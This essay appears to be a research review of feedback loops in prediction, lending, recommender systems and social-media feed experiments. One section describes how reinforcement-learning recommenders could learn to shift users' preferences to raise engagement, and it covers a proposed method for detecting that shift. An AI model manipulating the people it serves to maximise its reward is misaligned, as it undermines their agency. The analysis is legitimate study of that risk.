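*Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) shows that retraining can also converge when the error has several low points, as it often does for neural networks, if the data respond to the model in a slightly different way. But *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) shows that finding a stable model can become intractable when εβ/γ is just above 1. In general, the problem is then as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only her own, and nobody knows a fast way to find one.

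Farina and Perdomo avoid the difficulty by choosing at random among several models. In the cutoff example, the school could pick at random between a model that predicts just under 50% and one that predicts just over. Half the students would graduate, and no single prediction would fit that record noticeably better. Farina and Perdomo prove that a similar mixture is stable however people respond, as long as it comes from a training method whose average error is eventually no worse than the best single model's in hindsight. Many common methods meet this condition. But the school may treat two identical students differently because it happened to use different models for them.

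### Borrowers who never get the chance to repay

These results assume that the institution sees what happens to everyone, but a lender learns whether applicants repay only if it gives them loans. It discovers its mistake when a borrower defaults, but not when it refuses someone who would have repaid. It therefore tends to correct mistakes in an applicant's favour, while mistakes against her can last indefinitely.

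Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, prove how badly this can go wrong. In a version of their example, every applicant would repay, but only 10% have a long credit history. The lender's model has one setting, zero or higher, for how much a long history counts. At zero, everyone gets a loan, but at any higher value only applicants with a long history do. If the setting starts above zero, the lender sees only borrowers with long histories, all of whom repay. Retraining on their records raises the setting to its maximum, so the lender becomes more confident in refusing the other 90%. Retraining on results from all applicants would instead lower the setting to zero.

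Nobody in this example changes her behaviour in response to the model. The missing data alone cause the error.

Valdrighi and colleagues propose a more cautious way to retrain. The lender uses actual repayments for the people it accepted. For each person it refused, it uses a range of plausible repayment probabilities and trains the model against the worst case in that range. This limits how far each update can be from what complete data would have produced. The limit is tighter when the lender refuses fewer people or has narrower ranges. In Valdrighi and colleagues' lending experiment, the method performed almost as well as retraining on complete data. But a lender that knows nothing about the people it refuses has to use a range from 0% to 100%, which gives only a weak guarantee. It could get better information by lending to some of them at random and accepting the extra defaults.

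### Five kinds of loop

In *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) reviewed 27 papers and sorted the feedback loops in automated decisions into five types, based on which part of the process a decision alters; all five can occur in lending.

| Loop | What the decision alters | Example in lending |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who comes forward | People from a group that lenders often refuse stop applying |
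| Individual | The person's actual characteristics | A loan, or a refusal, changes someone's ability to repay future debts |
| Feature | The measurements the model uses | A borrower's credit score rises when she repays |
| Model | The data for retraining | Only accepted applicants add repayment records |
| Outcome | The result the model predicts | A high interest rate makes default more likely |

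The urn for the two districts is a model loop, and the course example is an outcome loop. Several loops can operate at once. Pagan and colleagues find that they can make a bias worse, reduce it or leave it unchanged.

For the people being scored, it matters whether a feedback loop confirms an error about them or changes them. A lender who refuses 90% of good borrowers is wrong about them, and could discover this by lending to a random sample. A loop that changes people can make the prediction correct. Suppose two identical borrowers would each have a 90% chance of repaying at the ordinary interest rate and an 80% chance at a higher one. A bank wrongly rates one of them as riskier and charges her the higher rate. Borrowers like her then default twice as often because of the higher rate, and the bank's records appear to confirm its rating.

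An accuracy check would not reveal this mistake. The bank would have to compare similar borrowers who received different rates, ideally assigned at random. A correction may also come too late for a borrower whose default has already damaged her finances. Pagan and colleagues warn that one unlucky event in the past can disadvantage people even when the system measures their present characteristics perfectly.

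### What people can do about their records

These loops weaken the link between what people do and how institutions judge them. Someone in a heavily patrolled district can obey every law, but the district's crime count will still grow because of what her neighbours do and how many officers are watching them. A rejected loan applicant cannot show that she would have repaid. Both lose opportunities. They also lose part of what Sen calls the process aspect of freedom, because institutions judge them using records that depend on choices they did not make.

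A right to correct false records would help them only a little. Even if every incident in the police database is accurate, the database can mislead because it lacks the offences that nobody was there to see. The refused applicant has no false entry to dispute either. She would have to challenge how the lender collects its data, which requires knowing how the system works. In Avon and Somerset, even professional auditors could not find the list of variables.

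People adapt when they know what a system rewards. Pagan and colleagues call the resulting loops "adversarial", though the people involved may mean no harm. If a college publishes its admission rules, applicants can study to meet them. Some will become better prepared, while others will only learn to do well on the test. Borrowers may open extra credit lines to improve their scores without becoming better able to repay. Groups can also coordinate changes to their own data to influence what a model learns. A driver who does not know which routes the software treats as suspicious cannot adapt in any of these ways.

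## Do recommendation systems change what people want?

The borrower who was wrongly charged a higher rate became more likely to default, as the bank had predicted. A video feed might change its viewer in a similar way, by giving her the tastes it predicted. Public debate often conflates three claims about this. One is that recommendations narrow what a person consumes. Another is that they cause a preference shift, a change in what a person wants that results from using a system. The boldest is that training systems to maximise engagement leads them to make people more predictable, because doing so increases engagement.

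These claims need different evidence. The cooking-and-boxing feed narrowed without changing the viewer's tastes, so a log of her viewing could show narrowing but not a preference shift. To detect a shift, a researcher would have to offer her the same half-and-half mix before and after the feed narrowed, and check whether she finished less of the boxing. Even if she did, the feed might have changed her tastes by accident. To show that its objective was responsible, a researcher would have to compare systems trained for different goals.

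### Narrowing over two simulated years

Several studies have found that recommendations make each person's consumption more varied but everyone's combined consumption less varied. Researchers call this the diversity paradox. It can happen if a shop introduces every customer to something new but picks from the same few products each time. *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulation to examine how this pattern develops over time.

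Barlacchi and colleagues simulated the choices of 1,021 Amazon customers and 366 users of the music service Last.fm. The simulation began with six months of real purchases and listening histories, then ran for two years, with the simulated users making as many choices each day as the real people had made. The researchers tested eight recommendation methods at adoption rates from 0 to 100%. The adoption rate was the probability that a user picked from a list of 20 recommendations. Otherwise, the user chose independently from a personal set in which 40% of the items were popular with everyone, 40% were the user's own past favourites, and 20% were new to the user. At the end of each month, the program retrained the recommender on the accumulated choices and updated each user's personal set.

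The study measured diversity with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when a person divides her consumption evenly among items and approaches 1 when nearly all of it goes to one item out of many. Someone who plays four artists 25 times each has a Gini of 0. If she plays one of them 97 times and the others once each, her Gini is 0.72.

At the end of the two years, Last.fm users' listening was more varied when they followed more recommendations. On Amazon, the variety of each user's purchases differed little, but combined demand became much more concentrated. With a method called SpectralCF, the Gini coefficient for all purchases combined rose from 0.71 when nobody followed recommendations to 0.95 when everybody always did. Coffee, the most popular item, sold 36% more at 80% adoption than at 20%, while electrical outlets sold 86% less. The effects also depended on the method, and ItemKNN, which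 recommends items similar to those a user has already chosen, directed some Last.fm listening towards less popular artists.

The results so far resemble the paradox. But when Barlacchi and colleagues followed the same users month by month, each person's consumption became more concentrated at every adoption rate, on both services. Following more recommendations made users' consumption more varied at the start but didn't stop it from narrowing. Combined demand also became more concentrated, but the increase slowed, which suggests that concentration was approaching a limit.

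Individual diversity falls for much the same reason that an early lead persists in the Pólya urn. Choosing an item makes it more likely to appear in later recommendations and among the user's familiar options. The simulation also assumes that popularity influences people more when their past consumption is more concentrated, so consumption that has narrowed tends to narrow further.

These assumptions make it hard to attribute the whole decline to the recommender. Consumption narrowed even among simulated users with an adoption rate of zero, who never followed a recommendation. The measure may also exaggerate the effect, because it counts only items a person has already tried. Suppose a listener plays two artists 50 times each and then tries ten new ones once each. Her Gini coefficient rises from 0 to 0.74, which suggests that her listening has narrowed even though she has explored more artists.

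### A sleep reminder that kept people awake

Simulated users behave as their programmers assume. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) studied real users on a Chinese short-video platform with more than 400 million daily users. For a week in spring 2022, the platform ran a campaign to get people to bed. It recruited 28 celebrities to record short videos telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep.

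The platform randomly assigned 10% of its users to the campaign. When a user in this group opened the app between 1 and 5 a.m., the ranking software added a small bonus to the scores of the reminder videos until one appeared in her feed. Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 from the control group. About 18% of the campaign group received a reminder, versus 2% of the control group.

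During the week of the bonus, the campaign group used the app 14.75% more than the control group between 1 and 5 a.m., and 2.18% more overall. Eight weeks after the bonus ended, their night-time use was still 3.6% higher. Their total use stayed 0.8% to 1% higher for six weeks before the difference faded.

Luo and colleagues think the recommender learned from the campaign. Beforehand, it rarely showed celebrity videos to some people who would have watched them, so it collected no data that could correct the mistake. The lender who never learned whether rejected applicants would have repaid had the same problem. The bonus led the recommender to show these viewers a celebrity's videos, many kept watching, and retraining the recommender changed what they saw next.

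The feeds changed in a way that fits this explanation. Over the next eight weeks, games made up about 4.07% of recommendations in the campaign group and 3.92% in the control group, while books' share was 2.4% lower than in the control group. Categories that had already been common in the feeds of people who liked celebrity videos generally gained more.

Alternatively, the reminders might have worked as advertisements and given people a new taste for celebrities, which would be a preference shift. To test this, Luo and colleagues separated what the software recommended from how often people watched what it recommended. The recommendations moved towards categories related to celebrities, but people became more likely to watch recommended videos in almost every category, including those unrelated to celebrities. This suggests that the software got better at matching videos to viewers. It could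 also mean that people became more attached to the platform, although their viewing of live streams, which the campaign's ranking change did not cover, stayed the same.

The increase in use is more certain than the explanation for it. Luo and colleagues inferred the model's learning from changes in the feeds and did not observe its updates. They expected the share of celebrity content to change most for users who had seen a moderate amount of it before. The estimates fit that prediction, but the differences between groups were too small to distinguish from chance. If the explanation is right, a one-week campaign changed what people watched for two months without changing what they wanted.

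### Why a system might gain by changing its user

A recommender trained only to get the next click is not rewarded for changing someone's tastes, because any benefit comes later. But companies including YouTube and Meta have worked on recommenders that use reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to maximise its total reward over many steps.

Suppose a viewer receives ten videos a day and finishes six of them when the feed offers the mix she currently likes. If the feed switches to true crime, she finishes only four a day for the first ten days, then acquires the taste and finishes nine. The familiar mix produces more finished videos over the first ten days (60 against 40), but true crime produces more over 100 days (850 against 600). Software that maximises the 100-day total therefore scores higher if it changes her tastes, and it can find this strategy by trial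 and error without anyone at the company intending it.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell makes a more specific version of this argument. If a person's next click is easy to predict, a platform can easily find something she will click on, so a system that maximises clicks can get more of them by making people more predictable. This is the "steering" that Hardt and Mendler-Dünner described, applied to tastes. The incentive is to produce people who reliably watch, since a viewer who skipped everything would be perfectly predictable but worthless to the platform.

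Russell is also a co-author of a proposal for detecting such changes before a company releases a recommender. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, suggest the following procedure:

1. Train a model on records of what users saw and chose. The model estimates a user's preferences from her history, and an assumed rule predicts her next choice from those preferences.
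2. Let the new recommender interact with simulated users. The model predicts a choice, adds it to the user's history, estimates her new preferences, and repeats.
3. Compare these preferences with two baselines that are probably safe. One is the user's initial preferences, and the other is the preferences she would have developed with a feed of random items.

This model represents an item and a user's preferences as arrows. The item's value to her is high if the arrows point the same way, zero if they are at right angles, and negative if they point in opposite directions. An ordinary recommender maximises value under her current preferences, even if it has just changed them. Carroll and colleagues' penalised version maximises the sum of an item's values under her current preferences and under both baselines. It therefore loses reward when it shows her items she values only because the system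 changed her preferences.

They tested the idea on simulated users, whose true preferences they knew. The table gives the total value of the chosen items, averaged over 1,000 simulated histories.

| Preferences used to value the items | Short-run system | Long-run system | Long-run system with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| After a random feed | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

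The long-run system produced the most engagement, but the items it recommended were worth nothing by the users' original standards. The penalty reversed this but reduced engagement by 30%. These figures depend on knowing exactly how users' preferences change, which no company does. When Carroll and colleagues trained the penalised system on estimated preferences instead, the three values added up to 15.52, almost as high as the 16.05 in the table.

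This shows that the incentive can operate, but not that it does so on any real platform. The simulated users tend to adopt whichever preferences will make the feed more enjoyable. Carroll and colleagues also made users' choices less random for some tastes than for others, so that a long-run system could gain by shifting preferences. They acknowledge that real settings may differ. The short-run system also shifted preferences, though less strongly, so training systems only on immediate clicks would not necessarily prevent the problem.

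The baselines are also debatable, because a recommender that introduced someone to jazz would lose reward even if she came to love it and was glad of the change. Carroll and colleagues accept that their method will penalise some harmless changes, and treat a large departure from the baselines as a reason to investigate.

### What short experiments leave open

Large experiments with real viewers, published in 2025, tested recommendations in a setting like YouTube's and found limited short-term effects on people's opinions. The results count against the idea that a brief run of slanted recommendations is enough to convert most viewers, but they are much weaker evidence about the effects of years of use.

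Suppose each session moves a viewer's opinion by 0.1 points on a 100-point scale, and a fixed percentage of the accumulated change fades before the next session. If 10% fades each time, the change levels off at 1 point. If only 1% fades, it levels off at 10 points. A one-session experiment would measure the same 0.1-point change in both cases, and probably couldn't distinguish it from zero.

Short experiments also leave out much of the feedback loop. The recommender has little time to retrain on people whose opinions have changed, and video producers have no time to respond to a new audience. These limits don't show that large long-run effects exist. That claim needs evidence from longer exposure, which an experiment on X's feed, described in the next section, comes closer to providing.

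Some of the apparent conflict in this research comes from confusing effects on what people are shown with effects on what they think. Barlacchi and colleagues describe large studies as reaching opposite conclusions, because some found no short-term effect on political attitudes while others found that chains of recommendations lead to more extreme content. Both findings can be true, since platforms can offer people more extreme videos without changing most people's opinions.

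### Which items can a user reach?

Even if nobody's tastes change, a user may want to know whether she could get different recommendations by behaving differently. *Recommendations and User Agency* (Dean, Rich and Recht, 2019) shows how to calculate this from the recommendation model. A user can reach an item if some permitted change to her ratings would cause the system to recommend it. The paper defines a user's recourse as the percentage of unseen items she can reach, and calls an item available if at least one user can reach it.

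Suppose a service describes each film by two numbers, one for comedy and one for horror. It describes a viewer by her taste for comedy, *a*, and her taste for horror, *b*. To predict her rating for a film, it multiplies each of the film's numbers by the matching taste and adds the results. It then recommends the unseen film with the highest predicted rating.

| Film | Comedy | Horror | Predicted rating |
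|---|---|---|---|
| Farce | 4 | 0 | 4*a* |
| Slasher | 0 | 4 | 4*b* |
| Documentary | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Horror-comedy | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5*a* + 1.5*b* |

Nobody can reach the horror-comedy while the other three films remain unseen. Its predicted rating is always a weighted average of theirs (37.5% of the farce's, 37.5% of the slasher's and 25% of the documentary's), so it can't be higher than all three. Even a viewer who loves both genres equally, with *a* and *b* both at 1, gets a prediction of 3 for the horror-comedy and 4 for the farce and the slasher. If the service recommended two films at a time, the horror-comedy would become reachable. For a viewer with *a* at 1 and *b* at 0.5, its prediction of 2.25 puts it second, between the farce at 4 and the slasher at 2.

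Recourse also depends on which films a viewer has rated. If she has rated only pure comedies, changing those ratings alters *a* but leaves *b* at zero. The slasher's predicted rating stays at zero, so the slasher can never outrank the documentary. Rating a horror film as well would let her change *b*. In general, if the model describes each film with *n* numbers, a viewer who can freely change her ratings of *n* sufficiently different films can reach every available film.

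Dean and colleagues audited models trained on 10 million ratings of 10,681 films from the website MovieLens. When a model used 16 numbers per film, they could confirm that about 60% of the films were available to people who had seen fewer than 100. With 256 or 512 numbers, the figure was about 99%. The true percentages may be higher, because the audit used a quick test that misses some available films. Films that failed the test tended to have fewer and lower ratings. This could create another reinforcing loop, since a film that the system never recommends has fewer chances to collect ratings.

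People who could edit a long history of ratings could reach more films under more complex models, but people who could only rate five new recommendations could reach more under simpler ones. The latter group could also reach slightly more when the five films were chosen at random than when they had the highest predicted ratings. A service that shows people only films it predicts they will like therefore gives them slightly less power to change its recommendations.

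Reachability measures a viewer's opportunity to have a film recommended to her, but that opportunity may be only formal. If she had to give false ratings to thirty other films first, the opportunity would be like the right to vote at a polling station 200 kilometres away. Dean and colleagues therefore also measure how far she would have to depart from her existing or predicted ratings. Their measure covers a single round of recommendations and doesn't account for films she could find by searching.

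### Behaviour and the desires people endorse

A viewer who can redirect her feed still depends on the software to interpret her behaviour correctly. *Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026) argues that behaviour is a poor guide to the desires people endorse. Brown draws on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's distinction between first-order desires, such as the urge to keep scrolling, and second-order desires, which are desires about what to want. An unwilling addict has a first-order desire for the drug and a second-order desire not to want it. Brown holds that people are more authentically themselves when they act on desires they endorse on reflection.

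In the 1970s, Sen made the related argument that choices alone do not reveal what people prefer. Someone who sees a smoker light a cigarette cannot tell whether the smoker is enjoying a reward or is ashamed of having bought another pack. Brown gives the example of a person who skips one video and watches the next for twelve seconds. The software records the same twelve seconds whether she wants more videos like it, found it eye-catching but a waste of time, hated it, or looked away from her phone because her spouse was talking to her.

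Brown cites an experiment by the economists Allcott, Gentzkow and Song as evidence that people often act against the desires they endorse. The economists let participants set limits on their phone use that were hard to override. 78% set binding limits and kept using them into the final weeks, although nobody paid them to. The experiment reduced screen time by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. This is good evidence that many people use their phones more than they would choose in advance, but it does not show how much of the excess is due to recommendations.

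Brown's argument also affects how to interpret the sleep-reminder experiment. Luo and colleagues describe the later recommendations as a better match for what viewers wanted. But a viewer who enjoyed staying up until 3 a.m. and one who regretted it the next morning could leave identical records, and the software would learn to keep both watching. Luo and colleagues leave open whether the changes made people better off.

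Brown concludes that current recommenders frustrate second-order desires by design. This may be too strong, since he also notes that platforms demote posts they classify as clickbait or low-quality news. Platforms could also ask people what they want to see, which a later section examines. But stated desires can mislead too, for example if someone asks for documentaries because she thinks she ought to like them.

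Recommendations can also help people discover desires that they go on to endorse. Ellie House, a BBC journalist, realised that she was bisexual after Netflix recommended more and more series with lesbian storylines or bisexual characters and Spotify suggested a "sapphic" playlist. A system that penalised every departure from her initial preferences might not have made those recommendations. A change in preferences therefore does not in itself reduce a person's agency, and much depends on whether they endorse the change and understand how it came about.

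That understanding is hard to get when the software gives no reasons. Brown imagines a woman, Farah, who considers herself a progressive Muslim but whose feed keeps showing her posts aimed at conservative Muslim women, mainly because of the neighbourhood she lives in. Not knowing this, she concludes that she must be behaving like a conservative, and limits contact with her conservative relatives to correct it.

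## Do the effects of a ranked feed last after it is switched off?

In 2023, users of X, formerly Twitter, could choose between two feeds. In the default feed, a ranking algorithm added posts from accounts the user did not follow, moved some posts up and hid others. The chronological feed showed posts from accounts the user followed, newest first. Because users could switch feeds on their own, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, could test what happens when people start or stop using a ranked feed without the company's cooperation.

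### Switching X's algorithm on and off

The polling firm YouGov recruited American adults who said they used X at least several times a month. At the start, 76% of them used the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one. Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned participants to one of the two feeds, regardless of which they had used before, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks between July and September. The final survey had 4,965 respondents, and about 85% of them said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time.

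This design contains two experiments. Among the 1,206 people who began on the chronological feed, some stayed there and others moved to the algorithmic feed, so comparing the two groups shows the effect of switching the algorithm on. The same comparison among the 3,759 people who began on the algorithmic feed shows the effect of switching the algorithm off.

The table gives the effects in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's answers vary. If the answers follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.12 moves someone from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile. The brackets contain 95% confidence intervals, the ranges of effects reasonably compatible with the data.

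| Outcome | Switching on | Switching off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | 0.14 (0.03 to 0.25) | −0.06 (−0.12 to 0.01) |
| Conservative policy priorities | 0.11 (0.02 to 0.20) | 0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Trump is unacceptable | 0.08 (0.01 to 0.16) | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | 0.12 (0.03 to 0.21) | 0.01 |
| All policy and news attitudes combined | 0.12 (0.04 to 0.21) | 0.02 |
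| Conservative share of followed accounts | 0.17 (0.03 to 0.31) | 0.01 |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Switching the algorithm on made people use X more and moved their opinions in a conservative direction. For example, they gave more priority to issues such as inflation, immigration and crime, and they were 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. Several of the confidence intervals come close to zero, so the direction of these effects is better established than their size. The effects appeared mainly among Republicans and Independents, but the sample was too small to compare political groups reliably.

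Neither switch changed which party people identified with or their affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly they feel towards their own party than the other. These attitudes may be too settled to move much in seven weeks. However, in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi and colleagues (2024) changed affective polarisation by re-ranking hostile political posts.

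Switching the algorithm off had no detectable effect on any of the political attitudes. This effect probably does differ in size from the effect of switching it on. Detecting only one of the two effects would not prove that, because the other might be harder to measure. But if the effects were equal and opposite, the two estimates for all attitudes combined would add up to about zero. They add up to 0.14, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.05 to 0.24 implied by the published P values.

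### How the algorithm changed the chronological feed

Several hundred participants installed a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds, one algorithmic and one chronological. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the algorithmic feeds and 14.6% of the chronological ones, while the share of liberal posts differed by one percentage point. The feeds differed more in who wrote the posts. Political activists wrote 27.3% of the posts in the algorithmic feeds and 21.5% in the chronological ones, while news organisations wrote 11.3% and 26.7%, respectively.

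Some people who switched the algorithm on began to follow the activists it showed them. The share of conservative activists among the accounts these people followed rose by 0.18 standard deviations (0.05 to 0.32), but how much they followed liberal accounts did not change significantly. A chronological feed consists of posts from followed accounts, so new follows change what it shows. At the end of the study, the share of posts by conservative accounts was 9.0 percentage points higher (2.6 to 15.5) in the chronological feeds of people who had switched the algorithm on than in those of people who had never switched. The first group was not using its chronological feed at the time, but would have seen these posts after switching back. The two groups' chronological feeds had not differed in this way before the experiment.

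Suppose a woman follows 100 accounts, 15 of them conservative, and all accounts post equally often. The algorithm introduces her to 12 more conservative accounts, and she follows them all. If she then switches the algorithm off, conservative accounts write 24% of her feed instead of 15%, and that share lasts until she changes which accounts she follows. Someone who has used the algorithmic feed for years will already have followed many accounts this way, so switching it off stops the algorithm's suggestions but leaves the accounts found through them.

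### Whether this is hysteresis

On X, the list of accounts a user follows could preserve the algorithm's effect after the user switches it off. This resembles the hysteresis in the share rule.

The final survey answers are consistent with this.

| Average answer or percentage of people | Stayed chronological | Switched on | Stayed algorithmic | Switched off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy priorities shared with Republicans | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
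| Investigating Trump is unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| No positive view of Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Follows a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

The three groups that had recently used the algorithmic feed gave similar answers, which differed from those of the people who stayed on the chronological feed. After seven weeks, the people who switched the algorithm on gave answers close to those of its long-term users.

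But the evidence for persistence combines results from two groups of people who had chosen different feeds before the study began, and nobody in the experiment switched the algorithm on and then off again. Those on the chronological feed were slightly older, more often white, more educated and more likely to use X for news. The asymmetry remained when Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for these differences, but they acknowledge that unmeasured traits could contribute to it. For instance, people who want more control over what they see may more often choose a chronological feed and may also react differently to a ranked one.

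Because the algorithmic feed is X's default, many people on the chronological feed had probably used it before opting out. If its effects always lasted, these people should already have shown them when the study began. Perhaps the effects had faded, X's algorithm had changed, or people who opt out were less affected in the first place.

Seven weeks is also too short to distinguish a permanent change from a slow recovery. If people each month unfollow 5% of the remaining accounts they found through the algorithm, half will be gone after just over a year, compared with within two months at a rate of 30%. The final survey took place while people were still on their assigned feeds, so it could not measure this. It also asked about the news of 2023, and a changed opinion about the investigations into Trump might fade or become irrelevant even if people keep following the accounts.

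A more direct test would switch the algorithm on for a random group of people who use the chronological feed, switch it off again, restore the original list of followed accounts for half of them, and survey everyone months later. If opinions returned to where they had been only in that half, that would be good evidence that the new follows had sustained the change. Gauthier and colleagues randomised feeds but not follows, so their experiment shows that the algorithm changed both follows and opinions but doesn't prove that the follows sustained the opinions.

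Users exercised agency when they chose to follow these accounts, and some may be glad to have found them. But if a user switches the algorithm off because she dislikes its influence, the accounts it led her to follow still shape her feed, so she gets less control than the setting seems to offer. To undo that influence, she would need to know which accounts she followed because of the algorithm's suggestions and how her feed would have looked without them.

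### The Facebook and Instagram experiments

Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta on a similar test during the 2020 US election, three years before the X experiment. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, they report moving a random group of consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the default algorithmic feeds to chronological ones for three months. These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, and on Facebook they saw less uncivil content and more content from moderate friends. The researchers still found no significant effect on polarisation, political knowledge or other key attitudes.

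In a companion experiment, the team removed all reshared posts from the feeds of a random subset of 23,000 Facebook users. Princeton SPIA (2023) reports that these users saw far less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources, but that their polarisation and political attitudes again did not change.

If Facebook's algorithm had already influenced whom people followed, three months without it might not have been enough to reverse that. The X experiment suggests this explanation for such results, because it too found no effect on political attitudes when people switched the algorithm off. Many readers instead took the results to mean that feed algorithms have little political influence. One comment on the project in Stanford GSB's *A Surprising Discovery About Facebook’s Role in Driving Polarization* likewise says the results do not show that "historically, social media didn't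 create polarization".

The asymmetry therefore makes the two studies compatible, but it does not show that Facebook's algorithm once had the effect that X's did. Guess and colleagues did not test what happens when users with a chronological feed switch an algorithm on. Algorithmic feeds also contained less political content than chronological ones on Facebook and Instagram in 2020, but more on X in 2023. An algorithm that reduces political content might have had little effect on political opinions even when it was first switched on.

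Gauthier and colleagues also point to experiments in which people left Facebook altogether. Leaving in 2018 reduced political polarisation, and leaving during the 2020 election lowered reported support for Trump, although the second result was not significant by the researchers' own threshold. These results fit Gauthier and colleagues' explanation, because people who leave stop seeing the accounts they follow as well as the algorithm's suggestions. But they also lose access to friends, groups and everything else on the platform, so these experiments cannot isolate the algorithm's effect.

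### The dispute over Meta's emergency changes

After the 2020 election, Meta made temporary emergency changes to Facebook's ranking to limit false claims about voter fraud. This complicates the 2020 study because the changes affected its control group, the ranked-feed users with whom Guess and colleagues compared their chronological users. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) argue in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that the original paper failed to account for this.

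Bagchi and colleagues show that the emergency measures reduced the misinformation that the control group saw. Readers might therefore wrongly conclude that Facebook's ordinary algorithm protects people from misinformation better than a chronological feed does. According to Courthouse News, Michael Wagner, the study's independent observer, said Facebook had announced the changes publicly but the researchers had not discussed them widely.

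This criticism is strong for exposure but weaker as an explanation of why the study found no effect on attitudes. The emergency changes could have hidden such an effect only if the extra misinformation in an ordinary feed changes attitudes within weeks, and a later experiment suggests it does not. According to AdNews' *STUDY: Cutting misinformation on Facebook and Instagram changed nothing* (2026), researchers reduced content from untrustworthy sources by about 70% for more than 15,000 users over three months. They found no measurable effect on belief in false claims, trust in mainstream media or polarisation, even among people who had previously seen the most misinformation. However, this experiment, too, reduced such content for people who had already been exposed to it, so it cannot rule out lasting effects from that earlier exposure.

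The dispute also raises a problem for any study that depends on a platform. Researchers often publish their plans in advance so that they cannot choose a convenient analysis later. According to a summary by UCD, one critic's university, the critics worry that a company can learn from these plans what the researchers will measure. The company has no duty to announce changes to its algorithm, so it could make itself look better during a study. The critics do not claim to have shown that Meta did this. Gauthier and colleagues avoided this risk by working independently of X, but X could still have changed its algorithm during the seven weeks without their knowing.

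### How ranking changes what people post

These experiments all measure effects on people who read posts, but a ranking can also affect the people who write them. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, calls engagement ranking a selection environment, in which some messages get more reach, people who post learn which messages spread, and the supply of information gradually changes for everyone. Short experiments could then find little persuasion even while the platform's content was getting worse.

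The first step has good support. Posts in X's algorithmic feed averaged 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed. News organisations' share of the feed fell by more than half under the algorithm, and activists' share rose by about a quarter. Anyone who wants an audience on X therefore has a reason to write more like an activist and less like a newspaper.

It is also plausible that people respond to this incentive. The accounts promoting self-harm on Instagram adapted when the company restricted searches for their material, and commercial publishers can see detailed figures for every post. But a difference between feeds does not show that any publisher changed its writing, which neither the X experiment nor the 2020 experiments measured. Clementson's claim about the long-run supply of information is a reasonable hypothesis, but the size of the effect cannot be inferred from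 these results.

If he is right, a ranked feed's effects could last through publishers, much as they do through the accounts people follow. Even if a platform abolished ranking for everyone, newspapers that had closed would not reopen, and writers who had built an audience through outrage would still have that audience and the habits that attracted it. The supply of content might eventually recover, but probably more slowly than the platform could change its software.

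### Why randomising readers misses part of the effect

An experiment on individual readers compares people with different feeds on the same platform. The comparison works if one person's feed does not affect what another person sees. It fails when ranking changes what publishers write, because the group with chronological feeds then reads posts by publishers who have adapted to everyone else's ranked feeds.

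Suppose that 20% of posts on a platform express outrage before it introduces ranking. Ranking rewards outrage, so publishers produce more of it, and the share rises to 30%. The algorithm also puts these posts near the top, so they make up 40% of a ranked feed. Researchers then move 10,000 of the platform's 100 million users to a chronological feed. They find 40% outrage in the ranked feeds and 30% in the chronological ones, and conclude that ranking adds 10 percentage points. The full increase is 20 points, but the chronological group still sees half of it because publishers have no reason to change back for 0.01% of their audience.

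A larger sample would not solve this, because with a million users in the chronological group, the researchers would only measure the same 10 points more precisely. The error can also go in the other direction. If activists on one side gain from ranking and their opponents learn to copy them, the overall political slant may be smaller than the effect on an individual reader suggests, even as the whole platform's tone becomes harsher.

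Researchers could instead randomise whole groups of people who mostly read one another, such as countries or language communities, and follow the publishers as well as the readers. But randomising twenty countries would give far less precise estimates than randomising 5,000 individuals, and publishers may take years to adapt. Few researchers could run such an experiment without a platform's help, which would again raise the problem of independence from the platform.

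Surveys of individual beliefs may also miss a collective effect. The essay *We're getting the social media crisis wrong* argues that the main danger of social media is distorted collective understanding, more than individuals' false beliefs. For example, voters might keep their own opinions but come to think that most of their opponents are extremists, and then refuse to compromise with them. A question about voters' own policy views would not detect this. The essay presents its argument as a partly speculative interpretation that readers should treat with scepticism. If it is correct, ranking could reduce people's ability to make decisions together without changing what most of them believe.

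### Similar problems without a ranking algorithm

A rival explanation is that much of the harm comes from how people follow and share, and would occur without a ranking algorithm. *Can We Fix Social Media?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) tested this by simulating a small social network. Each of its 500 users was a language model playing a character based on a respondent to an American election survey. In each of 10,000 steps, a user could write a post about a news story, repost something or follow someone.

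The network developed three familiar problems. About 92% of follows were between users of the same party. The top 10% of users had 75–80% of all followers. More partisan users also had slightly more followers, with a correlation of 0.11.

Larooij and Törnberg attribute these results to a reinforcing loop between sharing and following. When someone reposts a message, her followers discover its author, and some begin to follow that author too. These new followers' reposts then introduce the author to still more people. If people mostly repost what provokes them or agrees with their politics, those reactions also shape who follows whom.

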